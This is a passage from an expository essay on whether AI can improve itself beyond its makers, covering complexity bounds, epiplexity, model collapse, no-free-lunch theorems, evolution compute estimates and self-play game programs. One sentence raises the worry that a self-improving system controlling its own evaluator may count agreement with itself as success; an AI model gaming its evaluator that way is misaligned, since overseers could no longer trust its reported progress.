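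If the proof were valid, nobody could learn anything, since a child who will one day do algebra could already do it. The essay *Complexity and Intelligence* compares this kind of reasoning to the idea that Einstein's mother must have been an excellent physicist.

Speed gains can still run out quickly. Yampolskiy describes an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster, applied to its own code. He supposes that the first pass makes it 20% faster, the second 3%, and that after a few more passes it stops improving. The compiler improves without becoming more complex. How long such gains last depends on how inefficient the first version was and how much its methods can change, and the complexity bound gives no information about either.

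### What a closed program cannot find out

Part of atroyn's argument holds. If someone tosses a coin and hides it, a program with no evidence about the toss cannot deduce the result, and neither can any successor it writes. The same is true of every fact that depends on how the world happens to be, such as the melting point of a new alloy or what a customer wants.

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, states an inequality about procedures that use observations and background information to study an unknown mechanism. A procedure's output never contains more information about the mechanism than the observations and background information together contain.

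The inequality sets a ceiling, but a program may be a long way below it. Zenil gives the example of a list of n positions that has a 1 in a single unknown place and a 0 everywhere else. With 1,024 positions, the whole list contains 10 bits of information about where the 1 is. A program that has inspected none of the list has 0 bits. After it inspects half the list, it has on average

10 − ½ × 9 = 5.5 bits,

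because half the time it has found the 1, and half the time it still has 512 places to search. Nobody has added any data, but the program knows more. Similarly, an AI system with a large collection of scientific papers could improve for a long time by drawing conclusions that nobody had drawn, and it could also read more papers or run experiments.

Mathematics sets another limit on closed programs. The earlier proof about the halting problem shows how to build, from any supposed solver H, a program D that H gets wrong. D is H plus a fixed number of extra instructions, so a 1,000-bit solver fails on some program only slightly longer than itself, and no solver can handle all programs much longer than itself. A commenter under atroyn's argument mentioned a similar result for prediction. A program that can eventually learn to predict every sequence up to some high level of complexity must itself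 be highly complex.

These tasks require high complexity, but adding complexity doesn't necessarily help. *Complexity and Intelligence* points out that a program can raise its complexity by taking in random bits without getting any better at mathematics. The essay also expresses doubt that observing the world would help with the halting problem. A closed program with unlimited memory could work through every possible series of observations, and its own reactions to them, without becoming more complex. It could therefore find any proof that real observations might have led it to. This would take an impractical amount of computation, so a real program would do better to ask someone else.

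### Logical depth

*Complexity and Intelligence* gives an example of how far Kolmogorov complexity is from the everyday idea of complexity. A short program simulates the evolution of 10⁴⁴ organisms, holds a competition between them, and prints the winner. The winner might have organs, instincts and an elaborate chemistry, yet its Kolmogorov complexity is no greater than the length of the program.

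In the 1980s, the physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure that does capture the difference. The logical depth of an object is roughly the time it takes to produce the object from its shortest description. (The exact definition also allows descriptions a few bits longer than the shortest, in case one is much faster.) A million zeros are shallow because a short program prints them quickly. The results of a million coin tosses are also shallow, because their shortest description is essentially a copy of them, which is quick to print. An object is deep if it has a short description but every such description takes a very long time to run. The winner of the simulated competition is probably deep, and so are AlphaZero's learned values after many games.

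A program can print a string more complex than itself by at most a constant, but a short program can print a very deep string if it runs for long enough. Bennett also showed that a fast computation that starts from something shallow is very unlikely to produce something much deeper. A deep object therefore contains the result of work that someone would otherwise have to repeat, which also describes a trained program well.

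Depth doesn't measure usefulness, though. If someone encrypted a blank page a trillion times in succession, and there were no shortcut, the result would be deep, but it would look like noise and a learner could do nothing with it.

### Epiplexity

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) propose a measure that separates noise from patterns a learner can use. The measure depends on how much computation the learner has available.

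A program P that assigns probabilities to possible data within a time limit T can describe data X. The description takes |P| bits for the program and, on average, log₂ 1/P(X) more bits for what P fails to predict. Of all such programs, the one with the smallest total defines two quantities: its length is the epiplexity of X, and the remaining bits are the time-bounded entropy.

Suppose the data consist of a million bits. A 50-bit program that treats every bit as a coin toss leaves a million bits unexplained. A 20,000-bit program that captures some patterns leaves 700,000. The second program has the lower total of program length plus unexplained bits, at 720,000, so the epiplexity is 20,000. If that program takes more time than the limit allows, and no other program within the limit has a lower total than the 50-bit one, the epiplexity drops to 50. Pure noise and endless repetition both have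 low epiplexity at any reasonable time limit, because a very short program does as well as any other.

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. For a simple estimate, they plot a network's error against the amount of training data and take the area between the curve and its final level. The area is small if the error drops at once or never drops. A long, steady decline makes it larger and means the network keeps learning structure.

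Finzi and colleagues' clearest experiment uses cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of cells that contain 0 or 1, and at every step a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. There are only 256 such rules. The researchers filled rows of 64 cells with random values, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first.

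| Rule | What a cell does at each step | What the models learned | Unpredictable part | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value | almost everything, very quickly | low | low |
| 30 | becomes 1 if either its left neighbour is 1, or at least one of itself and its right neighbour is 1, but not both | nothing | maximal | almost none |
| 54 | flips if at least one neighbour is 1 | more and more, slowly | medium | high |

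Under rule 15, the final row is the first one shifted by 48 places. Rule 30 produces something that looks like noise to any observer with limited time. Rule 54 produces small patterns that travel along the row and collide, and a network can learn these even if it cannot work through all 48 steps. The three generating programs have almost the same length and take the same number of steps, so Kolmogorov complexity can't be used to distinguish their effects, although only rule 54 gave the networks much to learn.

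Finzi and colleagues claim that computation creates information in this sense. An observer with unlimited time could work out the final row from the first and so learns nothing from seeing it, but an observer with limited time gets patterns that it could not have worked out alone.

A learner may even need a larger program than the one that generated its data. In another experiment with rule 54, networks with little computing power did best by learning more and more about the travelling patterns. Above a certain level of computing power, networks that wrote out the intermediate rows suddenly did better, and the measured epiplexity fell sharply, probably because they had found the simple rule and had enough computing power to apply it 48 times.

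Finzi and colleagues also quote Ilya Sutskever's example of a detective novel. The author can choose the murderer first and then write the clues, but a program that predicts the name at the end has to work it out from the clues. The researchers tested a version of this with sequences of eight symbols, in which fixed probabilities determined each next symbol, and hid some of the probabilities from the network. The network learned to estimate the missing ones from the sequence so far, a skill the program generating the sequences did not have. So a model trained on human writing need not be limited to the abilities its writers used, although this experiment was much simpler than predicting the text of a novel.

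The mathematical results are weaker than the experimental ones. Finzi and colleagues prove, on a standard cryptographic assumption, that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, which is very slow. They think it likely, but have not proved, that there is no general limit on how much longer the best model can be than the program that made the data. They also warn that epiplexity measures how much structure a model has absorbed, not whether that structure is useful for a particular task. Their work removes the supposed barrier to self-improvement, but it does not show that a program will choose computations worth learning from.

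### Models trained on their own output

Some loops give a program nothing worth learning. Zenil considers a language model that generates text and a successor that learns only to imitate it. Let Q be the old model's probabilities and R the successor's. The successor's average error on the old model's output is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R),

where H(Q) is the unavoidable uncertainty in the output and D(Q‖R) measures how far R differs from Q. The second term is never negative and is zero only when R equals Q. The best possible successor is therefore an exact copy. If the old model answers a question correctly 70% of the time, a perfect imitator will also be right 70% of the time. Zenil concludes that pure self-imitation has no direction of improvement.

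In practice the copy is worse, because it learns from a limited sample. In Zenil's simplified model, each generation draws N examples from the previous one and adopts their frequencies as its new probabilities. Diversity (the chance that two random outputs differ) shrinks on average by a fraction 1/N per generation. With the 70/30 split and 100 examples per generation, average diversity falls from 0.42 to about 0.15 after a hundred generations. Eventually the model always gives the same answer, which may be the wrong one.

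An earlier version of the paper claimed that such collapse is inevitable if the share of outside data in each round of training tends to zero. Zenil's later analysis corrects this, because the outcome depends on the accumulated effect of the outside data over all rounds. Suppose the outside share is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on. If sampling errors are negligible, the model's initial error shrinks to 1/(t + 1) of its original size after t rounds, and so tends to zero. With shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, it never falls below half its original size.

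Zenil's result about self-imitation covers only systems in which the successor's sole objective is to match its predecessor's output. It doesn't cover a chess program that plays against itself, a program that writes proofs for a proof checker, or one that rewrites code and measures how fast it runs. These systems can improve even if the share of human-written material falls to zero, because what they keep depends on the rules of chess, the proof checker or the measured speed. Zenil thinks broad self-improvement is harder because the evaluator may also have to improve, and a system that controls its own evaluator may count agreement with itself as success.

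He also compared three loops on 48 hidden rules, each of which generated a series of bits. All three loops started with the same eight bits and ran for 14 rounds. The first added its own predictions to its evidence. It predicted later bits with 54% accuracy, hardly better than guessing, and identified one of the 48 rules. The second received one true bit per round from a random position, reached 99% accuracy and identified 42 rules. The third received the true bit at the position it was most uncertain about and identified all 48. Each loop's current rule always fitted all the evidence it had accepted, so checking for consistency would not have revealed the first loop's failure.

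The comparison somewhat favors outside evidence, because the true bits provide direct information about the answer, as the score did in the game with the 20-bit string. A proof checker provides much less. In another experiment, Zenil kept the evidence fixed at 16 bits and allowed longer and longer candidate rules. The best method's accuracy on the next 64 bits rose to 75%, compared with 54% for a small neural network trained on the same 16 bits. More search extracted more information from the same data, though Zenil had made sure that the right rule was among the 11,250 candidates.

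### Von Neumann's threshold

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could build another machine as complicated as itself. Factories make products simpler than themselves, but living things produce offspring that are equally complicated and, over many generations, more complicated. He suggested that machines below a critical size can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines that are equally or more complicated, and that this process might become explosive.

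*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) quotes his explanation that by "complication" he meant "the potentiality to do things", not how involved the object itself is. His claim therefore doesn't conflict with the output bound, which limits the length of a description and not what the described machine can do.

Von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing machine has two parts, a working machine and a tape that describes it. The machine follows the description to build a new machine, then copies the description without following it and gives the copy to the new machine. Because the tape is copied, the description doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on forever. If the tape changes before the machine copies it, the new machine can differ from its parent and pass the difference on.

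With the same trick, a program can always obtain its own complete text and compute with it, as Stephen Kleene proved in 1938. This answers one of Yampolskiy's worries about self-improvement, that a system would need all its memory to hold a model of itself and that any memory added for the purpose would need modelling too. His related point about time is sounder, because a program can't generally predict what it will do faster than by doing it.

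Zhang and colleagues propose a similar threshold for language models. They conjecture that a system can sustain self-improvement only if it can introspect, meaning simulate its own operation and use the result to decide what to change. They use Kleene's theorem to prove that such programs exist, but only hypothesize that current models fall below the threshold and that this is why the models' self-improvement stalls. They admit that nobody has a scale for measuring a language model's complexity, so they describe the threshold only by what a system above it could do.

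They review a method in which a model repeatedly criticises and revises its own answers, and report that it stops helping after a few rounds. They also cite work showing that language models often fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse. These findings fit the conjecture, but they fit Zenil's explanation at least as well, since a model that judges its own answers lacks an independent evaluator. Natural selection is a problem for any stronger version of the conjecture, because it produced human beings from much simpler organisms and nothing in the process had a model of itself. Zhang and colleagues claim only that introspection may be necessary for completely autonomous self-improvement, so under their claim a program could still improve without it by testing altered copies of itself against an outside standard.

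## How much search it takes to reach intelligence

Universal search will eventually find a better program if someone can test for it, but the search time doubles with each extra bit in that program. A practical search has to try promising candidates early, but some well-known theorems seem to imply that no way of choosing them is better than any other.

### The no free lunch theorems

In 1996, David Wolpert proved a "no free lunch" theorem that any two learners do equally well on cases they have not seen, averaged over all possible problems. In 1997, he and William Macready proved that any two search procedures that never look in the same place twice also do equally well, averaged over all possible problems.

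A world that lasts three days is small enough to check by hand. Each day is wet (1) or dry (0), which gives eight possible histories. Two learners see the first two days and predict the third. "Same" predicts that day 3 will be like day 2, and "Change" predicts that it will differ. Two searchers look for a wet day, one checking the days in the order 1, 2, 3 and the other in the order 2, 3, 1.

| Weather on days 1, 2, 3 | "Same" | "Change" | Days checked, order 1, 2, 3 | Days checked, order 2, 3, 1 |
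|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | right | wrong | 3 (none wet) | 3 (none wet) |
| 0 0 1 | wrong | right | 3 | 2 |
| 0 1 0 | wrong | right | 2 | 1 |
| 0 1 1 | right | wrong | 2 | 1 |
| 1 0 0 | right | wrong | 1 | 3 |
| 1 0 1 | wrong | right | 1 | 2 |
| 1 1 0 | wrong | right | 1 | 1 |
| 1 1 1 | right | wrong | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 4 right | 4 right | 14 | 14 |

A cleverer learner would also get four right, because for any first two days, one history continues with a wet day and another with a dry one.

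The totals are equal because the table counts every history once. Suppose instead that each day has an 80% chance of being like the day before. Then 000 and 111 each have a probability of 0.32, and 011 and 100 each have 0.08, so "Same" is right 80% of the time and "Change" only 20%. (The search theorem needs slightly less than equal weights. It holds whenever shuffling the days leaves the probabilities unchanged.)

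Equal weighting is a very strong assumption about the world. With 100 days there are 2¹⁰⁰ histories, almost all of which look like coin tosses, and someone who had seen 99 days would still have only a 50% chance of predicting the last one correctly. Solomonoff's method gives any pattern with a 10-bit program a weight of at least 1/1,024, however many days there are. Neither people nor software could learn anything in a world where all histories were equally likely, so the theorems can't show that human intelligence has an advantage over software.

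### Inductive bias and narrow learners

A learner's inductive bias is the set of assumptions that makes it prefer some explanations of its data over others. "Same" is biased towards steady weather. The theorems imply that every learner needs a bias that suits its problems.

A learner with a strong bias can need much less data. Suppose mushrooms differ in four yes-or-no features, and a learner must work out which of the 16 combinations are poisonous. There are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible rules. A learner that treats them all as equally likely still has 64 left after seeing ten combinations, and any given unseen combination is poisonous under half of them. A learner that assumes a single feature determines whether a mushroom is poisonous has only eight rules to consider, and three well-chosen examples can identify the right one. But if mushrooms are poisonous only when they have exactly two of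 the features, this learner will never find the rule.

*Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) describes an objection to unlimited self-improvement based on a trade-off between the speed and breadth of learning. Faster learning needs a stronger bias, which restricts what the system can learn and makes it more likely to get stuck. According to the objection, any learner fast enough to be useful must therefore be narrow.

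Hall replies that individual scientists often have the wrong bias and never get the right insight, but the scientific community can search through possible biases until one fits some part of reality. His example of a maverick who changed a field is Alfred Wegener, who proposed continental drift. Hall argues that if engineers can build a machine as capable as a scientist, they can also build a community of such machines.

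Choosing between biases takes little data. Suppose 1,000 learners, each with a different bias, are all tested on the same fresh examples. By a standard statistical bound, about 2,100 examples are enough to be 95% confident that every learner's measured accuracy is within five percentage points of its true accuracy. For a million learners, about 3,500 examples are enough. Training the million learners takes more computation than choosing between them.

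A community's search is also biased, because it assumes that a learner that did well on the test examples will do well on similar ones. That assumption would be false in a world where all histories are equally likely. Hall concludes that science, and hence machine learning, has no upper limit, but he has shown only that a group can be much less narrow than its members. Software doesn't need unlimited generality to surpass its programmers, though, since they may not have it either.

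### The Ingenia theorem

The right bias may still be too hard to find. In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved that using machine learning to find a program that behaves like a human being is intractable, which means that the time required grows too fast for any realistic computer as the problem gets bigger. They accept that human thought may be a form of computation, so their argument does not depend on the strong reading. In their view, any AI systems that companies build in the near future are at best "decoys" that look like minds.

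In their proof, they imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has error-free data and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is as follows.

- **Given:** a size limit of K bits, and a source of examples. Each example consists of a situation s and something a person might do in it. A probability distribution D determines how often each example comes up.
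- **Find:** a program A of at most K bits that chooses a human-like behaviour in a random situation noticeably more often than blind choice would.

In symbols, Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε, where B is the set of all possible behaviours, Bₛ is the set of human-like ones in situation s, and ε is a small margin. If 10 out of 1,000 possible replies to a question are human-like, random choice succeeds 1% of the time, and a program that succeeds 2% of the time might meet the standard. This low standard makes the result stronger, because if even a 2% success rate is out of reach, so is a convincing imitation.

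The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver is again given examples from a distribution and a size limit, but there are only two possible behaviours. Either some program within the limit gets every example right, or no program within the limit does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and the task is to decide which.

Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding values that make a long logical formula true. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, although nobody has proved it. The proof shows that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also give one for Perfect-vs-Chance.

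1. Suppose that a fast learning method L solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance and give its examples to L as if they were records of human behaviour.
3. If a perfect program exists, L returns a program that beats chance. If no program beats chance, L cannot return one that does.
4. Test the returned program on fresh examples to find out which has happened.
5. L has now solved an NP-hard problem quickly, with only a small risk of error. If that is impossible, L does not exist.

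### Human behaviour and arbitrary data

Critics of the proof object to step 2. The examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow any distribution, including the output of a cipher designed to look random. A method for learning human behaviour only has to work on data that people produce, but the proof assumes, without justification, that it must work on all other data too.

Finding values that make a logical formula true is NP-hard in general, but there is a fast method for formulas made up entirely of two-part conditions such as "A or not B". The general result doesn't imply that this special case is hard. Human behaviour may also be a special case that is much easier than the worst case.

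To repair the proof, someone would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to show that the hard distributions are human-like. They would also have to account for the particular learner's inductive bias, because a system that fails on ciphers may do very well on conversation. Limiting the proof to some subset of human behaviour would help only if someone could define that subset and show that it is hard. A report in Neerlandistiek (2024), an online journal of Dutch studies, on a talk by Iris van Rooij describes the learning problem as NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models", and an inductive bias provides such assumptions.

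Van Rooij still defends the conclusion. In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), van Rooij and Guest advise psychologists to study the scope and limits of computational models of thought. In *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, Radboud University's announcement of the article, van Rooij cites the group's earlier research for the claim that training can never bring AI systems to human-level cognition. She adds that even "astronomical" resources would not get them close.

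I think "never" would be too strong even if step 2 were sound. NP-hardness concerns how fast the required computation grows as problems get larger, and it sets no minimum for a problem of any particular size. The theorem is also about imitating people, and software can get better results than people without imitating them.

Nearly all children learn human behaviour from examples, which is another difficulty for a general claim that nobody can. However, their brains start with a suitable inductive bias that natural selection produced.

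### Natural selection as an existence proof

Natural selection is generate and test on an enormous scale. Mutation and sexual reproduction generate variants, the environment tests them, and the survivors pass on their genes. This process produced human beings without requiring any understanding.

This undermines the regress argument's conclusion that an intelligence must stand at the start of the chain. Before brains existed, nothing intelligent could have chosen the procedure that led to them. Someone who shares benjayk's views could answer that the laws of nature are non-algorithmic and that evolution depended on them. But nothing in the known mechanism of mutation and selection requires those laws to be non-algorithmic, and computers operate under the same laws.

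Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, quote David Chalmers's argument that evolution produced human intelligence by a mechanical process, and that if evolution can do this, people can probably do it too, before long. They describe two ways to support the second premise. One is to argue that the problem can't be extremely hard if a blind process solved it, so clever engineers should be able to solve it too. The other is to argue that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat the evolutionary process.

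Both ways require that evolution found intelligence fairly easily, and there is some theoretical reason to doubt that it did. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* examines theories that people think quickly because they evolved well-adapted shortcuts or specialised modules. It treats evolution as a random process of mutation, reproduction and selection, and concludes that no such process can reliably find the right shortcuts or modules in a reasonable time. Evolving a general-purpose problem solver is tractable in this model, but the brain then has to do the difficult computation itself. Like other results of this kind, these concern what a method can do reliably in general, whereas evolution only had to succeed once on one planet.

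### What evolution cost

Shulman and Bostrom estimate how much computing power it would take to repeat the evolution of intelligence. They count only the evolution of nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old, because engineers who have electricity don't need to reinvent the chemistry that powers cells.

1. There are about 10¹⁹ insects in the world. If each has 10⁵ neurons, like a fruit fly, they have 10²⁴ between them. Other animals might raise the total to 10²⁵.
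2. Simulating one neuron for one second takes about 1,000 operations with a very simple model and 1.2 million with an electrically realistic one. The most detailed models need up to 10,000 times more than that, while the crudest might need only a hundredth or a thousandth as much as the simple one.
3. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer has to run a billion times faster than life.

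The estimate ranges from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations a second, although the figures given multiply out to about 10³⁴ at the low end. The fastest supercomputer at the time performed 10¹⁶. Ordinary computers were becoming ten times more powerful about every 6.7 years, so a century of progress at that rate would multiply computing power by about 10¹⁵ and only just reach the bottom of the range.

The real requirement could be much lower, because evolution was an extremely wasteful way to produce intelligence. Most selection was for other things, such as resistance to parasites. Bigger brains use more energy and take longer to mature, so selection often worked against them. The same lethal mutations also kept recurring. An engineer could avoid much of this waste, but Shulman and Bostrom have no good way to estimate how much that would reduce the search. They suggest that the reduction could be 5,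 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and that the argument might need a reduction of as many as 30.

Shulman and Bostrom's figures also leave out the environment. Animals evolved in the physical world, and simulating that world in complete detail would take far too much computation. Robots could evolve in the real world instead, but that might take millions of years. Shulman and Bostrom think a simple artificial environment could work better than a realistic one if its designers made it reward abstract reasoning and set gradually harder problems. This is plausible, but the designers would have to do much of the work that natural selection did.

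*Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (Yampolskiy, 2018) quotes Matt Mahoney's estimate of the number of operations performed by all living things. The Earth has about 10³¹ cells, mostly bacteria, with a million DNA base pairs each. If cells copy themselves about every million seconds, life has performed roughly 10⁴⁸ copying operations in three billion years, or closer to 10⁵⁰ operations counting reading genes and making proteins. Mahoney put the world's computing power at about 10²⁰ operations a second and calculated that, if it grew tenfold every five years, it would match the biosphere by about 2080.

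A computer as fast as the biosphere would still need three billion years to repeat the biosphere's 10⁵⁰ operations. That speed is about 10³³ operations a second, which computers would reach by 2080 at Mahoney's growth rate. Finishing in a year would require a computer about three billion times faster, which would not arrive until the 2120s at the same rate.

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made a much lower estimate of about 10⁴¹ operations for the total computation of all nervous systems during evolution. Shulman and Bostrom's range corresponds to between about 3 × 10³⁸ and 3 × 10⁵¹ operations over a year. The estimates vary so widely mainly because nobody knows how much of the activity in a neuron or cell a simulation would need to include.

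### Why nobody had evolved large programs

Yampolskiy also asked whether evolutionary methods had ever produced non-trivial software from scratch without human help. He counted a program as non-trivial if an average experienced programmer would need at least an hour to write it. As of 2018, he had found no examples. AI Programmer, one system he discussed, took 5,700 generations to evolve a program that printed "hi" and more than six million to evolve one that printed "I love all humans".

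He gives two explanations. The first is a shortage of computing power, which faster computers would eventually solve. Faster computers would help much less with the second, which is that working programs are scattered through a vast space with no gradual path between them. Changing one character in a program usually breaks it, so a search gets no indication that it is close.

Yampolskiy is reluctant to rely on the second explanation alone because he thinks it would also imply that species could not have evolved. But genes are not source code, so that may not follow. Hall quotes the computer scientist John McCarthy, who found it very hard to see how a genetic code could represent such varied animals and still let small genetic changes make so many interesting differences. Hall infers that evolution must involve some technique that keeps the search manageable as organisms become more complex.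 Otherwise, he argues, it would have stalled at single-celled life. If he is right, programmers could speed up their own searches by finding a representation in which small changes are more often useful.

### Whether the Earth was lucky

All these estimates assume that repeating evolution once would be enough. Shulman and Bostrom ask readers to imagine that intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. Any intelligent beings who did evolve would still find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if intelligence evolved almost everywhere. Human existence therefore can't show by itself that intelligence evolves easily. An engineer who repeated Earth's evolution might get nothing more intelligent than algae.

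Philosophers disagree about how to reason from one's own existence. Suppose God tosses a coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. On the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of the group that exists. Everyone is in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1% are after tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is evidence for possibilities with more people in them. Tails then starts out a hundred times more likely than heads, and your room number cancels this out, so heads and tails end up equally likely.

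The self-indication assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be many more observers. But it does so almost regardless of the biological evidence, which many people find hard to accept. Under the self-sampling assumption, that evidence matters, and Shulman and Bostrom find two useful kinds.

Some animals became intelligent separately from human ancestors. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses have good memories and use tools. Crows and elephants also evolved considerable intelligence independently. The selection effect guarantees that observers will find intelligence in their own ancestry, but not in other lineages, so these cases suggest that getting from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal is not extremely hard. They don't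 show how hard it was for nervous systems to originate, or for the last step to human intelligence to occur.

The other evidence is when people appeared. Suppose intelligence required n very unlikely steps in a fixed order, each of which would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. Among the rare planets where all n steps happen in time, the proportion that finish within the first fraction x of the habitable period is xⁿ. People appeared after roughly 80% of the Earth's habitable period. With three such steps, about half of the successful planets would be at least this early (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). With seven, 21% would be, and with twenty, about 1%. So there were probably only a few such steps, and it is very unlikely that more than one of them occurred in the six million years since human ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

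Repeating evolution could still take vastly more computation than any of the estimates if it involved a few hard steps that depended on luck. The regress argument would still fail, because luck is not a form of intelligence.

### Why gradient-based learning can be cheaper

Modern machine learning mostly calculates which changes will help, whereas evolution tries a change and sees what happens. The adjustable values in a neural network are numbers, and a tiny change in one usually changes the output only slightly. The program can therefore use calculus to work out how quickly the error would rise or fall as each value changes. These rates together are called the gradient. Calculating all of them takes only about two or three times as long as running the network once, even if there are billions of values. The program then shifts every value a little in the direction that reduces the error.

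In the earlier game with the hidden 20-bit string, the program learned only how many bits were right and needed about 60 flips. A gradient is more like a list of which bits to flip, and with that list the program would find the string in a single step.

The gradient's advantage over random mutation grows with the number of values in the network. Suppose a network has a million values, and its error is the squared distance between their current setting and the best one. A mutation moves the setting in a random direction, which in a million dimensions is almost at right angles to the direction of the best setting. Even if each mutation moves the best possible distance, it removes on average only a millionth of the remaining error, so halving the error takes about 700,000 mutations. Following the gradient reaches the best setting in one step of the right length. Real networks have much more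 complicated errors and need many thousands of gradient steps, so the advantage is smaller than in this example, but it is still very large.

Learning also provides more feedback per trial than natural selection does. An animal's life affects selection only through the number of its offspring that survive, whereas training a language model to predict text produces a separate error for every word, or part of a word, in the training data.

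Shulman and Bostrom's figures for neurons allow a comparison between learning and evolution. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons. At the simple model's 1,000 operations per neuron per second, simulating a brain for twenty years would take about 6 × 10²² operations. The same model gives about 3 × 10⁴⁴ for a billion years of evolution, roughly 5 × 10²¹ times as much. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is a few hundred times the figure for twenty years of a human brain and a negligible fraction of the figure for evolution.

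This comparison understates how much search the language model required, because part of the work was done before training. Engineers chose its design after decades of research, and it learned from text written by people whose brains had evolved. Training it from that starting point took far less search than producing intelligence from nothing. But software can surpass its programmers wherever it starts, even if they and their ancestors provided the starting point.

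Gradients require a score that changes smoothly, and many tests don't provide one. A program either passes its tests or fails them, and a chess game ends in a win, a loss or a draw. A learner can instead make many random attempts and make the choices that led to success more likely next time. This works well if some attempts succeed now and then. If only one attempt in a trillion succeeds, the learner will almost certainly see only failures, which give it no way to tell which choices to make more likely.

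## Tests of programs against the people who made them

Since the 1950s, researchers have used games to test whether a program can outplay the people who wrote it. Board games suit learning from success and failure because a beginner who plays another beginner wins about half the time.

### Samuel's checkers program

Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, claimed that a computer could learn to play better checkers than its programmer. His program looked between three and twenty moves ahead. It scored the positions it reached, then worked backwards, assuming the opponent would always choose the most damaging reply. The score was a weighted sum of features of the position, such as how many moves each side had available. Samuel listed 38 features, and the program used 16 at a time. It had to learn how much each feature mattered and whether the feature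 was good or bad.

1. On each turn, the program compared the score it had given the position on its previous turn with the score that looking ahead now produced.
2. If the earlier score was 4 and the new one was 10, the formula had underrated the position. Features that had raised the earlier score then deserved more weight, and features that had lowered it deserved less.
3. The feature whose contributions matched these corrections worst received a mark. After eight marks, the program replaced it with one from the reserve list.

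Nobody had to tell the program which positions were good, because looking ahead supplied the corrections.

Samuel had the program play against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its formula after every move, while Beta kept the same one for a whole game. When Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's formula. After Alpha lost three times, the program set the weight of the leading feature in Alpha's formula to zero. This drastic change could move Alpha away from a formula that no small adjustment would improve.

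Alpha won 16 of its first 28 games and lost 12. Some fairly good amateurs who tried the program in the third quarter of the series called it tricky but beatable, and by the end it seemed to be approaching the level of "a better-than-average player". Samuel reported that eight to ten hours of playing time were enough to learn this much. After the 28 games, the program played the middle of the game well but still could not win a standard ending with two kings against one.

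Samuel supplied the rules of the game, the learning procedure and the list of features. He also built in the fixed assumption that having more pieces than the opponent is good. If he had reversed that assumption, the program would have learned to play better and better "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose.

Arthur Samuel's checkers program outplayed him but lost to the best human players. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* quotes an account of its public matches by Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist who later worked on a much stronger checkers program, Chinook. In 1962, Samuel's program beat Robert Nealey, whom IBM described as one of the country's foremost players. Schaeffer thinks Nealey's results never justified that description. Nealey lost from a drawn position after one terrible move, although the program later made a blunder that would have let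 him draw. In a rematch of six games by post, Nealey won one and drew five. In 1966, the program played four games against each of the two contenders for the world championship and lost all eight.

### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

Half a century later, the AI company DeepMind built game programs that needed no list of features. Its AlphaGo, which had learned partly from records of human games, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) describes its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which trained without any human games. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the original AlphaGo by 100 games to 0, according to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017).

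*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). AlphaZero starts with a neural network whose adjustable values are random, then repeats a cycle.

1. **Guess.** Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each move, **p**, and a prediction of the result, v, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win.
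2. **Search.** The program explores possible continuations 800 times. It favours moves that the network considers likely, that have led to good positions, and that it has not yet tried often. The share of visits each move receives becomes a new set of probabilities, **π**.
3. **Play.** The program chooses moves for both sides according to **π** until the game ends. The rules then give the result z, which is −1, 0 or +1.
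4. **Retrain.** The program adjusts the network so that v moves closer to z and **p** moves closer to **π**.

Suppose the network gives a strong move a probability of only 10%, but the search spends 480 of its 800 visits on it. The new probability is 60%, and retraining moves the network's guess in that direction. The next search starts from better guesses and so produces better probabilities still. The quantity that retraining reduces is

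(z − v)² − **π** · log **p** + c‖θ‖².

The first term measures the error in the predicted result, and the second measures the mismatch between the network's guesses and the search. The third discourages very large values in the network. Here θ stands for all the network's values, and c is a small constant.

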